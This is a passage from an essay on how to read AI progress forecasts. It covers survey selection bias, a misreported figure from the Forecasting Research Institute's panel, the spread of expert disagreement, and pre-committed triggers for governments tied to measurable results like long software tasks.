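Forecasts can depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about AI. The AI Digest survey is an extreme case, because it reached people mainly through the website's newsletter and social media. It used much the same definition of high-level machine intelligence as AI Impacts and ran at about the same time as the December 2024 survey. Half of its respondents expected such machines by 2030, 12 years before the researchers' date.

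The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of AI progress to its panel and asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that each one best matched reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. This was an error, because someone certain that progress will be moderate would also answer 23% if they thought 23% of the panel would call it rapid. The Institute changed how *Introducing LEAP* reported the figure after readers pointed this out, and titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* forecast, published a detailed explanation of the mistake.

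A single date also hides wide disagreement among the experts. On the panel, a quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. Across all the questions where the panel could express uncertainty, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. The middle half of the experts' distribution for AGI spans 26 years, so a move in their date from 2050 to 2047 in the next survey would be small by comparison.

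### Deciding in advance what would count

These problems are a reason to pay less attention to the exact date and more to what would change it. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide beforehand which results, such as AI completing several-week software projects, should make them reassess their assumptions. Deciding beforehand makes it harder to explain away a surprising success or to treat an ordinary one as a turning point because it was widely publicized.

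A useful trigger needs a deadline and a consequence for failure as well as for success. Suppose a government would prepare for AGI to arrive within five years if an AI system completed a weeks-long software project by 2028. If no system has done so by then, the government should become somewhat less concerned. Otherwise it will only revise its expectations in one direction. How much it should revise them is still a judgment about how closely long software projects are related to AGI. But if the government states that judgment before the result, others can criticize it and later check whether the government did what it said it would.

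Someone must also be able to tell whether the condition has been met. A project of three working weeks takes 120 hours, but METR's current tasks can reliably measure only up to 16 hours. Governments that want to use this trigger would first have to pay for longer tests.
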